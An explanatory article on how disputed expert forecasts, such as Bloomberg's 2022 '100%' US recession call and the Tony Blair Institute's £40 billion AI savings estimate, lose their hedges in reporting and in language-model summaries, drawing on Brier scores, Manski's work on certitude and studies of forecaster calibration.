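# How language models should treat disputed expert forecasts that their sources state as settled

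## What goes wrong when a model repeats a disputed forecast as fact?

A language model learns to write by predicting the next fragment of its training text, an enormous body of writing that includes news articles, company reports, blogs and government web pages. Some of this text contains contested forecasts, meaning predictions on which informed experts give materially different probabilities or magnitudes. Writers often state these forecasts as settled, with no probability, range, attribution or mention of dissent. A person who asks a language model whether a recession is coming may therefore get one side of a dispute as plain fact.

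The forecasts of a US recession in 2023 make a good test case, because the numbers are public and the date has passed.

### The forecast of October 2022

On 17 October 2022 a Bloomberg report opened by calling a US recession within 12 months "effectively certain". This was based on a statistical model by Anna Wong and Eliza Winger of Bloomberg Economics, which used 13 macroeconomic and financial indicators. The model put the chance of a recession by October 2023 at 100%, up from 65% at the previous update. The full report, which ThinkAdvisor ran as *Forecast for Recession Within Year Hits 100%* (2022), also noted that other forecasts were less certain, and that 42 economists in a separate Bloomberg survey put the chance at 60%.

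News coverage largely dropped those qualifications. The headline of Fox Business' *US recession odds rise to 100% as inflation squeezes the economy* presents one model's output as the odds of a recession. Kennedy named the model in the first sentence of *A U.S. recession in the next 12 months is 'effectively certain'*, but her headline mentions only the certainty. TheBlaze's *Economists predict near 100% possibility of recession by this time next year* attributes the forecast of a model's two authors to "U.S. economists" in general.

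*Bloomberg Forecast* (2022), a statement for the Republicans on the House Ways and Means Committee, repeated the forecast three days after Bloomberg's report and less than three weeks before the midterm elections. Its headline was "100 Percent Chance of Biden Recession", and its first sentence included the claim that the recession "will happen much sooner". The statement also quoted the passage of Bloomberg's report that gave the best grounds for doubting that headline.

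No recession came. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2023) estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the second quarter of 2023 and 4.9% in the third. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee of academics sets the official dates of US recessions, lists none that began after February 2020.

The forecast's own figures gave reason to doubt it. The forecasting model put the chance of a recession at 25% within 10 months, 73% within 11 and 100% within 12. That puts 48% of the probability on month eleven alone and 27% on month twelve, so three quarters of the forecast depended on a recession starting in a period of about sixty days, most of a year ahead. By NBER's count, US expansions since 1945 have lasted 64 months on average, which makes the chance that a recession begins in an ordinary month of growth about 1.6%. The model's figure for month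 eleven was thirty times that. Month twelve is even harder to believe, because if the economy got through eleven months without a recession, one was certain to begin within the next thirty days. The phrase "effectively certain" depended on that assumption, which few people would have bet on.

The jump from 65% to 100% also looks smaller when the forecasts are compared by end date. Bloomberg's report did not give the date of the previous update, but suppose it was a month old. Then the old 11-month window and the new 10-month window ended on the same day, and the chance of a recession by that day had fallen from 30% to 25%. The old 12-month window and the new 11-month window also ended together, and the chance for that period had risen from 65% to 73%. If so, much of the jump came from the 12-month window moving forward to include a month in which the model already placed the recession. Wong's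 later account fits this. In Odd Lots' *This Is Why We Didn’t Have a Recession in 2023* (2023), a Bloomberg podcast transcript, she explained that her team had wanted to time a recession month by month, whereas rival models gave one vague number for the year ahead, and that the model's forecasts had all pointed to the second half of 2023.

### Scoring a certainty against a 63%

In the same month, The Wall Street Journal surveyed 66 economists. On average, they put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 63%, up from 49% in July, according to the Journal's article *Economists Now Expect a Recession, Job Losses by Next Year*, as it appears in Kanebridge News. Like the Bloomberg model, they judged a recession more likely than not, and none came. But their error was much smaller, and a simple formula can measure the difference.

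The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged if there are several forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The Bloomberg model scored (1 − 0)² = 1.00, the worst possible, and the Journal's survey scored 0.63² ≈ 0.40.

BQ Prime's *Odds of U.S. Recession Within Next Year Climb to 60%, Survey Shows* reports the 60% result from Bloomberg's own survey, which ran from 7 to 12 October 2022. A month later, Goldman Sachs' *Macro Outlook 2023* (2022) put the probability at 35%, citing output that had just grown at a 2.6% annual rate, the 261,000 jobs employers had added in October, and a recovery in household incomes after tax and inflation. A forecaster with no view could have used the long-run average, which Goldman Sachs' *The probability of a US recession in the next year has fallen*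 puts at 15% for any 12 months.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Brier score (no recession) | Score had a recession come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics model | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wall Street Journal survey, mean | 63% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Bloomberg survey | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Goldman Sachs | 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Long-run average | 15% | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The last column shows why readers should not infer much from the one before it, since a single outcome cannot rank these forecasters by skill. If a recession had begun in September 2023, the order would have been exactly reversed, and the long-run average would have looked too low.

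A single miss refutes a forecast of 100%, because that forecast leaves no chance that the event won't happen. The economists' average forecast of 63% left a 37% chance of a year without a recession, and events with a 37% chance happen often. Rounding changes this comparison only slightly. If the model's true output was 99.5%, rounded up to 100%, it gave a year without a recession a chance of one in 200. The economists' average still gave that outcome 74 times the probability.

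Testing the 63% takes many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. With a hundred separate forecasts of 63%, chance alone would move the observed frequency by about five points either way, so a forecaster whose events happened only half the time would stand out. With ten forecasts, the same forecaster could easily pass for a good one. A hundred economists predicting the same recession count as one test, because they will all be right or wrong together. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because someone who gives a 15% chance of recession every year will be well calibrated in the long run but will never warn anyone of a recession.

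The Brier score has a further property that bears directly on what a language model does to a forecast. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they actually hold. Suppose an event has a true chance *p* and someone states *q*. The expected score works out as

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and nobody can reduce it. The first is the penalty for misreporting, and it vanishes only when *q* equals *p*. If someone restates a sound forecast of 63% as fact, so that *q* = 1, the expected score rises from 0.23 to 0.37. A person who knew nothing and answered "50%" to every question would average 0.25. In general, a flat assertion has an expected score of 1 − *p*, which is worse than 0.25 unless the event has at least a 75% chance. Most contested forecasts are well below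 that, so stating one as fact usually leaves the reader worse informed, by this measure, than saying "it could go either way".

Repeating a disputed forecast as fact also harms decisions. A firm deciding whether to lay off staff ahead of a slump might well do so if told the slump is certain, but hold off if told the probability is 63%.

### Chance, disagreement and attribution

An answer can easily confuse the chance that an event will happen, how much experts agree about it, and how certain it is that a source predicted it, because any of the three can be at or near 100%.

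Even the makers of the Bloomberg model did not quite treat its 100% as the chance of a recession. Wong told Odd Lots that models of this kind are purely empirical and contain no economic theory, and that hers was only a small part of what went into her team's recession call. A probability calculated from an equation is conditional on the equation being right. A reader in late 2022 who thought the Bloomberg model as likely to be right as wrong, and who would otherwise have accepted Goldman Sachs's 35%, should have put the chance of a recession at 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 35%, or about 68%. The Money Illusion's *The year of living dangerously*, a blog post written before the outcome was known, asked whether the 100% meant "metaphysical certitude", given how badly economists had done at predicting earlier recessions.

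The survey average of 63% does not show how widely the economists disagreed. Their individual answers ranged from 1% to 100%, according to EconomicGreenfield's *The October 2022 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2022). Ten economists would average 60% if they all agreed that the probability of a recession was 60%, but also if six were certain of a recession and four were certain there would be none.

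Journalists often confuse the probability of a recession with the share of economists who expect one. Daniel (2023), in *Economists were mostly dead wrong about America crashing into recession*, wrote that 70% of economists in a Bloomberg poll the previous December had expected a recession. Bloomberg's October survey had reported a probability, so the 70% was quite possibly a probability too. The same article also cites an actual share of economists: 58% of those polled by the National Association for Business Economics thought the chance of a recession in 2023 was above one half. Axios' *Why some economists still think a recession is coming* (2023) said that "virtually 100% of economists" had at one time expected a recession. That is hard to reconcile with a survey in which the average answer was 63% and at least one economist said 1%. The figure may come from the Bloomberg model's 100%,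 which was the output of a single model rather than a share of economists.

It is well established that in October 2022 Bloomberg's model gave a 100% chance of a recession. This is still a fact about the forecast, and a language model has good reason to be confident of it because many websites repeat it. The mistake is to be equally confident about the economy itself. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Survey* (2022) did something similar with the Journal's poll. Under the heading "Experts Say the U.S. Will be in Recession Next Year", it accurately quoted economists who had put the probability at 63%. The heading is false, because those economists had said only that a recession was more likely than not.

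In October 2022, a language model could have answered that economists on average thought a recession within a year was somewhat more likely than not, but that their individual estimates ranged from 1% to 100%. It could have added separately that one Bloomberg model put the probability at 100%.

### Forecasts whose date has passed

An answer in December 2026 needs something else, because the forecast has expired. A language model may be able to tell that it has expired, depending on how the text reached the model.

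The article may have been in the training text. Training text ends at a cutoff date, so a model with a cutoff in early 2023 would have been trained on the recession headlines but not on the growth figures that contradicted them. Developers usually then finetune the model, which means training it more briefly on a smaller, more selective set of texts or graded answers. Finetuning shapes how the model responds and can also add to or change what it asserts. Many systems also search the web or a document store when a question comes in, and give the model the results before it answers. This retrieved text can be newer than the cutoff, but it can also come from a four-year-old page that looks new.

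TIME's *Forecasts for U.S. Recession Within Year Rise in Blow to Biden* (2022) is such a page. It carries the same Bloomberg report, and its hidden description, which search tools read, is still in the present tense: "A U.S. recession is effectively certain in the next 12 months". The page's data give a publication date of 17 October 2022 and a modification date of 14 October 2026. Software that relied on the later date would treat a failed forecast for 2023 as a current one for 2027. Writing "by October 2023" would have made this mistake less likely, because the meaning of "the next 12 months" depends on when it was written.

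A forecast's deadline can also pass before it is clear whether the forecast was right. On 1 October 2023, with the original year almost up, Wong and Orlik (2023) wrote in *A recession is still likely—and coming soon* that a recession remained the base case at Bloomberg Economics. They saw a better-than-even chance that NBER would eventually date one to the closing months of 2023, and noted that NBER normally makes the call several months after a recession starts. Opinion elsewhere was moving the other way. EconomicGreenfield's *The October 2023 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2023) records that two weeks later the Journal's new survey put the average probability of a recession at 48%, under the headline "A Recession Is No Longer The Consensus". As late as 14 December, Wong still thought October 2023 was a candidate for the start of a downturn, which would have made the 100%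 forecast correct. For some months after the deadline, then, an accurate answer would have said that the date had passed, the data looked strong, and the official verdict was still to come. Only later could an answer state without a hedge that no recession had begun by October 2023.

*The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reported a November 2026 forecast, still open, by Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics. According to the title shown in the browser tab, Oxford Economics sees a "deep and painful" recession ahead. Pearce claimed only that the next downturn, whenever it comes, will hurt more than usual because heavy government debt leaves less room for a rescue. He expects strong growth in 2027, above the 2.2% consensus of other forecasters. The article also cites a New York Fed model, based on the gap between long-term and short-term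 interest rates, that puts the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4%. A language model that relied on the browser title would tell a user in December 2026 that Oxford Economics is predicting a recession, even though Pearce expects a good year.

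## Why do sources state disputed forecasts as settled?

Bloomberg's 100% recession forecast was an extreme case of a common practice. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls the practice "incredible certitude", by which he means making an exact prediction from assumptions that don't justify it. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) explained that research conclusions come from combining assumptions with data. With the same data, analysts can only reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more, which makes the conclusion less credible. He identified six practices in which analysts take this too far.

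### Six ways to overstate a forecast

A conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may be false. Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress how each bill would affect the federal budget. In March 2010, the CBO estimated in a 25-page letter that President Obama's health care legislation would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The letter gave no range, and the New York Times reported the figure without questioning it. The legislation was expected to spend $940 billion on insurance coverage, so if coverage had cost 15% more and nothing else had changed, the deficit reduction would have disappeared. The CBO gave a range for the following decade because it thought the uncertainties that far ahead were too great for yearly figures. Manski objected that the first ten years were uncertain too.

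Dueling certitudes are exact predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. In the 1990s, two American research organisations, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, each estimated the cost of cutting US cocaine consumption by 1%. RAND's analysts modelled supply and demand and concluded that treating drug users was much more effective than any attempt to restrict supply. The Institute for Defense Analyses compared retail prices with efforts to stop the drug in producer countries, and concluded that those efforts worked at least as well as treatment. Manski (2018) recounts in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that a National Research Council committee later reviewed both studies and found neither a persuasive basis for policy. Someone who read only one of the studies would not have known there was a dispute.

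Conflating science and advocacy means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion decided in advance. This is hard to prove because it depends on motive. Google's *AI could be the key to unlocking a more efficient UK*, a blog post for the company's Public Sector Summit, reported that automation and AI could save the UK public sector up to £38 billion a year by 2030. Google Cloud had commissioned the research behind this figure from the consultancy Public First, which surveyed 415 public sector workers. Google sells computing services to governments, so it had an obvious interest in a large number. That is a good reason to check the assumptions, but it doesn't show that Public First chose them to please its client.

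Wishful extrapolation applies a result to a setting where there is little reason to expect it to hold. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, did this in *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), which it wrote with Faculty, an AI company. Citing Faculty, the institute reported that AI tools for sorting crime referrals had raised analysts' productivity by about 90%. It then applied the same figure to claims for a disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, and concluded that the government could clear the backlog of new claims in three months. Assessing someone's disability has little in common with sorting crime referrals. The institute also gave a more cautious estimate, in which a 30% gain would clear the backlog in ten months.

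That ten-month figure also looks like a case of what Manski calls illogical certitude, a conclusion that rests on an error of reasoning. According to the institute's footnote, 233,000 new claims were waiting in January 2023. Officials made 894,000 decisions that year, so 30% more would have meant an extra 268,000, apparently enough to clear the backlog in a little over ten months. But 935,000 new claims also arrived that year, 41,000 more than officials decided, so the backlog would have shrunk by only 227,000 and would not have cleared by the end of the year. Elsewhere in the report the institute put the backlog at 290,000, which would take about fifteen months to clear at that rate. The stated cost of "less than £100,000" covers only the fee for running a language model, at about 10p a claim.

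Media overreach is premature or exaggerated reporting of an analysis. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Bright and colleagues (2024) estimated that UK central government handles about a billion transactions with citizens each year, of which 143 million are complex and repetitive. They thought AI could help automate 84% of these, or about 120 million (12% of all transactions). Horton (2024) correctly reported the 84% as a share of repetitive transactions in her first sentence, but the headline, *Most government services could be automated with AI*, applied it to government services as a whole.

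### Why forecasters give one number

Manski attributes this to forecasters' incentives. Other researchers reward strong, novel findings, and the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. At a 1988 conference, after Manski presented a method that produced ranges, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." President Lyndon Johnson is supposed to have told an economist who offered him a range that "ranges are for cattle". A former CBO director told Manski that Congress would be very unhappy if the office attached uncertainty to its estimates. Staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis have defended publishing GDP as a single figure by saying that most users prefer it.

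These explanations are anecdotal, and Manski admits that he knew of no systematic analysis behind them. Because they explain false precision without justifying it, he looked for ways it might benefit society as a whole.

Manski found little evidence for the usual defence of stating disputed forecasts as settled, which is that people cannot cope with uncertainty. He points out that psychologists associate intolerance of uncertainty with generalised anxiety disorder, which affects between 3% and 7% of people during their lives. This is a weak argument, since a government minister can dislike ranges without having an anxiety disorder. His better evidence is that most people give sensible answers when surveys ask them for the probability of events in their own lives, such as losing their job. Even in experiments that find people overconfident, they don't usually claim to be certain.

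A more technical defence is that planning for a single scenario saves effort. Manski worked out when this is safe. Suppose every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and a planner gives probability α to one scenario. In that scenario the best plan is worth *b* and the second-best is worth *r*. In all the other scenarios, the worst case is that the chosen plan is worth 0 and some alternative is worth 1. So the most the planner could gain by considering every scenario is

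(1 − α) − α(*b* − *r*).

With α = 0.9, *b* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6, this comes to 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, so the shortcut does no harm. With α = 0.6, it is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, and the shortcut could do substantial harm. Planning for one scenario is therefore reasonable when that scenario is very likely and the best plan for it is clearly better than the alternatives. Contested forecasts rarely meet the first condition. A planner who treats one scenario as certain will also never seek more information or spread the risk.

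There is a better case for a single number when a group has to act on it together. The Census Bureau must supply one population figure per state to allocate seats in the US House of Representatives, even though every census contains errors. Budgets and company accounts also need single figures. Manski accepts point estimates here because a rule requires a number and the parties can agree on how to produce it, but he does not think anyone should treat the number as exact. American accounting standards allow estimates if the accountant clearly labels them as estimates and explains the method and its limits. Manski wants the CBO to do much the same by giving Congress one figure for the accounts, with a low and a high estimate beside it. Outside accounting, he finds the argument for a single number hard to defend, partly because a society that treats a question as settled has no reason to fund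 research on it.

### From a third of tasks to £40 billion a year

The best-known number in *Governing in the Age of AI* is its estimate that AI could bring the UK public sector gains of £40 billion a year. The estimate began with an exercise by a government unit, the Central Digital and Data Office, which found in 2023 that automation could take over almost a third of civil service tasks, the ones it defined as routine. The unit had not examined whether such gains were feasible or what they would cost. The institute took the unit's result from *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The relevant passage is in the watchdog's reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Request for information about the NAO report on ‘AI use in Government’* (2024).

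The Tony Blair Institute restated this finding in three ways: "at least a third of routine tasks in government" in one chapter, "approximately a third of tasks" in another, and "up to a third of public-sector tasks" in the executive summary. These are different quantities. If routine tasks make up a third of all tasks, a third of the routine ones is a ninth of the total.

To put a monetary value on the tasks, the institute took a third of £176.2 billion, the yearly staff costs of the public sector outside local government, and got about £58 billion. A ninth would have given about £20 billion. The calculation assumes that a finding about civil servants also applies to the doctors, nurses and soldiers covered by the pay bill, who far outnumber them. It also assumes that a third of tasks takes up a third of paid time, which may not be true, especially if routine tasks are quick or fall to junior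 staff. And an hour that AI frees up is worth an hour's wages only if someone makes good use of it or the employer stops paying for it.

The institute then assumed that the gains would arrive gradually between 2025 and 2029, adjusted them for inflation, and reached a total of £199 billion. A straight-line increase from a fifth of the gain in the first year to all of it in the last produces almost exactly this total with 5% inflation, the rate the institute used for some of its costs. On that schedule, the gain would be about £12 billion in 2025 and £71 billion in 2029. The £40 billion is therefore an average of gains that rise steeply, and the government could not expect it every year.

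The institute also wrongly described the £40 billion as what remained after costs. Its total of £199.7 billion comes to £40 billion a year before costs, and subtracting its own cost estimate of £9.2 billion from that total leaves £38 billion a year. The error is small compared with the assumptions above, but it is in the executive summary, which is the part most people read.

The wording also became firmer. On the same day, the Tony Blair Institute issued a press release titled *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024). Hughes (2024) also used "could" in *Embracing AI could save Government £40 billion a year, experts say*, but Biometric Update used "can" in *AI can save UK govt 40B annually, revolutionize public services*.

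| Where the claim appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute, chapter on costs | "could stand to gain as much as £40 billion a year" |
| Tony Blair Institute, executive summary | "stands to gain £40 billion per year" |
| Tony Blair Institute, press release, first paragraph | "could save up to £200 billion", if government "properly embraces AI" |
| Tony Blair Institute, press release, headline | "could save government £200 billion" |
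| Hughes, headline | "could save Government £40 billion a year, experts say" |
| Biometric Update, headline | "can save UK govt 40B annually" |

The institute had already dropped "could" and "as much as" in its own executive summary, so journalists were not mainly to blame. Hughes's headline is more cautious than that summary. The press release and both headlines also described a productivity gain as a saving. If AI frees up a nurse's time and she sees more patients, productivity rises but the government's pay bill stays the same.

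Seven weeks later, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* gave much lower figures. The institute now expected savings of £10 billion a year by the end of the Parliament elected that month, and £34 billion by the end of the next. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported that the plan would also eliminate 1.15 million jobs. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, since the later one counts money saved by employing fewer people, but the gap is still large. The straight-line version of the May estimate gives £71 billion for 2029, about seven times the July figure for the end of that Parliament.

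Other estimates were available from the start. In the sentence before its own £58 billion figure, the institute cited an estimate of £24 billion a year for generative AI from another think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research. Readers who saw only the £40 billion headline would have seen no sign that informed people disagreed.

### How summaries lose the qualifiers

Academic papers also tend to state their results more firmly in summaries than in the discussion. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a language model, to score from 1 to 10 how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The discussion had the lowest average score in six of the eight journals. This matters because abstracts are usually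 free to read while many full papers are behind paywalls, so a language model may have access only to a paper's abstract.

The evidence is only suggestive. All eight journals came from one publisher, and the model rated all three sections in a single answer, so its scores may partly reflect a general association between discussions and caution. Thelwall did not test whether models that have read only abstracts give overconfident answers. The two exceptions were the humanities and social science journals, where the sections scored about the same. Social science is the closest of the eight fields to economic forecasting.

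Language models can also remove qualifiers themselves. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific and medical texts from ten models. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping a quantity or a reference to the people studied, changing past tense to present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One model changed a result about a drug given at particular doses for 26 weeks into the statement that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option".

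Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with the summaries that experts had written for a medical journal. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broadened claim (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement, because odds ratios are close to ratios of probability only when an event is rare, as Manski explains in his criticism of medical research. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broadened claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is slightly less than twice the experts' rate.

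When the researchers told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broadened claim rose by a factor of 1.90. DeepSeek's medical summaries were more likely than the original abstracts to contain broad claims, by 26 percentage points under a plain request and by 67 points under the request for accuracy. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap fell from 11 points to 4. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem is not inevitable. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

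The edits Peters and Chin-Yee describe would also distort a forecast, although they did not study forecasts. A summary that drops the source, the date and the word "could" turns "The institute estimated in 2024 that AI could save..." into "AI saves..."

In a later experiment, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how people and models respond to such wording. They showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared in one of three forms: a generic claim such as "statins reduce the risk", a past-tense version, or a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". On a five-point scale, psychologists rated the generic claims as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical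 researchers by 0.48. The models rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. They also rated the claims as more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 1.05 points and DeepSeek by 0.69.

The researchers then asked which wording would best report a typical positive finding. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time, often because it sounded confident and direct, while DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans. Participants also rated hedged claims as slightly less credible than generic ones, which might be why writers avoid hedges. But they rated past-tense claims as slightly more credible than generic ones. If this carries over to forecasts, writers may be able to limit a claim with "economists predicted in October 2022" without making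 it less convincing.

Summaries written by models can end up in the training text of later models. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* estimated savings of £41 billion a year "if AI were used to its fullest possible extent". That figure corresponds to one-sixth of public sector workers' time, because it excludes professions such as nursing and some teaching, where the institute expected AI to reduce unpaid overtime instead of jobs. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As published GPT-4o's answers to questions about the paper. One answer pairs the £41 billion with a fifth of workers' time and leaves out the condition that AI be used to its fullest extent. That answer is on the open web, where developers can collect it for training as easily as the original paper.

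Forecasts can also start from a language model's output. In the same paper, the Tony Blair Institute discussed studies that use ChatGPT "as a form of the wisdom of the crowd", on the grounds that its training data reflect the accumulated knowledge of the world's population. An estimate from one language model could therefore reach a later one as a think tank's published finding.

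## How often have confident expert forecasts been right?

Removing the hedges from a forecast would do little harm if confident forecasters were nearly always right. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly questionnaire that began in 1968, gives a long record of American economists' forecasts to check this against. Its respondents, many of them senior economists at banks and large companies, give single figures for growth and inflation. They also divide 100% probability between ranges, putting perhaps 50% on growth of 2% to 3% and 20% on growth of 1% to 2%.

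Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, of the University of California, Berkeley, compared 16,559 forecasts by economists with what happened. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time, so a language model that repeated only those forecasts would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

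The economists put too much probability on one range. Campbell and Moore found little sign that the economists' forecasts leaned towards good news, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), so optimism does not explain the gap between confidence and accuracy. Economists with more experience were right more often, but they were also more confident, so experience did not close the gap.

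Counting hits this way is a strict test, because an economist who favoured growth of 2% to 3% gets no credit if it comes in at 3.1%. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed used a test that allows for the size of the miss. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), he divided squared forecast errors from 1982 to 2022 by the variance, a measure of spread, that each forecaster's own probabilities implied. If forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, this ratio averages one. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between two and four, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters had allowed for. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below one, so errors were slightly smaller than they had allowed for.

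The long-range estimates are imprecise. For growth, the ratio was clearly above one only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, Del Negro could not rule out a ratio of one, however far ahead the forecasts looked. If he is right, though, there is a large difference between near and distant forecasts that can't be seen in the overall figures of 53% and 23%.

### Recessions that economists missed

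The same difference appears in forecasts of recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 with the consensus forecast, the average across private forecasters. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%).

| Date of the consensus forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Share of recession forecasts that were right |
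|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

In April of the year before the one in question, the consensus forecast was right about whether output would fall in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Someone who always predicted growth would have been right in 1,153. A forecast of growth made that early was almost no help in judging the risk of recession, because economies that the consensus expected to grow shrank 11.4% of the time, compared with 11.7% for all economies.

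This does not prove that the economists were overconfident, because an economist who sees a 30% chance of a recession will normally still predict growth.

The economists' revisions are better evidence of a flaw. If forecasters use all the available information, the direction of their next revision should not be predictable from their last one. But when the consensus moved by one percentage point between October and April, it moved a further 0.35 points in the same direction, on average, by the following October, so the economists were taking in news too slowly. This pattern was weaker in recession years, when An and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero, so slow revision may not be the main reason that economists miss recessions.

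Official forecasters have done no better. Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) reported that Andrew Brigden, chief economist at Fathom Consulting, had counted 469 downturns since 1988, of which the International Monetary Fund had predicted four by the spring of the year before. In *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, Ahir and Loungani found that private forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. They also recalled that in late August 1990, a month into a recession, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that people who thought a recession had already started were "reasonably certain to be wrong".

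Bloomberg's 2022 forecast of a 100% chance of recession was an unusual kind of error, since economists miss recessions much more often than they predict ones that don't come. But the table also gives a reason to have doubted the forecast, because when the consensus predicted a recession before the year had begun, it was wrong more often than right.

Ahir and Loungani suggest that forecasters may lack the information to see recessions coming, have little incentive to predict them, or cling to their earlier views. Loungani told Bloomberg News that economists have no money at stake in these forecasts and that missing a recession rarely ends a career. An and colleagues found that economists underestimated booms too, which suggests that a lack of information is at least part of the problem and that forecasters are not just keeping quiet about recessions they can see.

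### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock carried out the best-known study of political experts. He followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years and by 2003 had analysed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Some of the predictions were outside the experts' own fields.

According to an online summary, *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock gave experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked them to divide ten points among these according to how likely each was. He then scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is how far someone gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

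In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his main finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) recount in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that he also found people forecasting outside their field were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise in the subject. But they point out that Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability, little practice and, perhaps most importantly, no quick and clear feedback.

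Moore, Tetlock and colleagues studied a forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency that ranked the competing research teams by Brier score. The researchers recruited 2,860 people, who made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events over three years. On average, the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3%, and by 1% among those who had training and worked in teams.

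The training took about an hour and halved overconfidence over the following year. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they fit, and watch for overconfidence and excessive caution.

The researchers varied training and teamwork experimentally, so they could measure the effect of each. They did not isolate feedback or rewards this way, so several things could explain why their forecasters were much better calibrated than those in Tetlock's earlier study. One possible explanation is that participants updated their forecasts as news came in, so the average includes forecasts made when the answer was already becoming clear. Even these forecasters were most overconfident when they were most certain.

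### Why experts underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology

The term "superforecaster" comes from the IARPA tournament. It means someone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament, or who later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters earned the title by predicting political events, and most are not specialists in the technologies they may later forecast.

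*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. For four months they forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI systems reached on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It also gives the probabilities they had assigned to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

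| Result that AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

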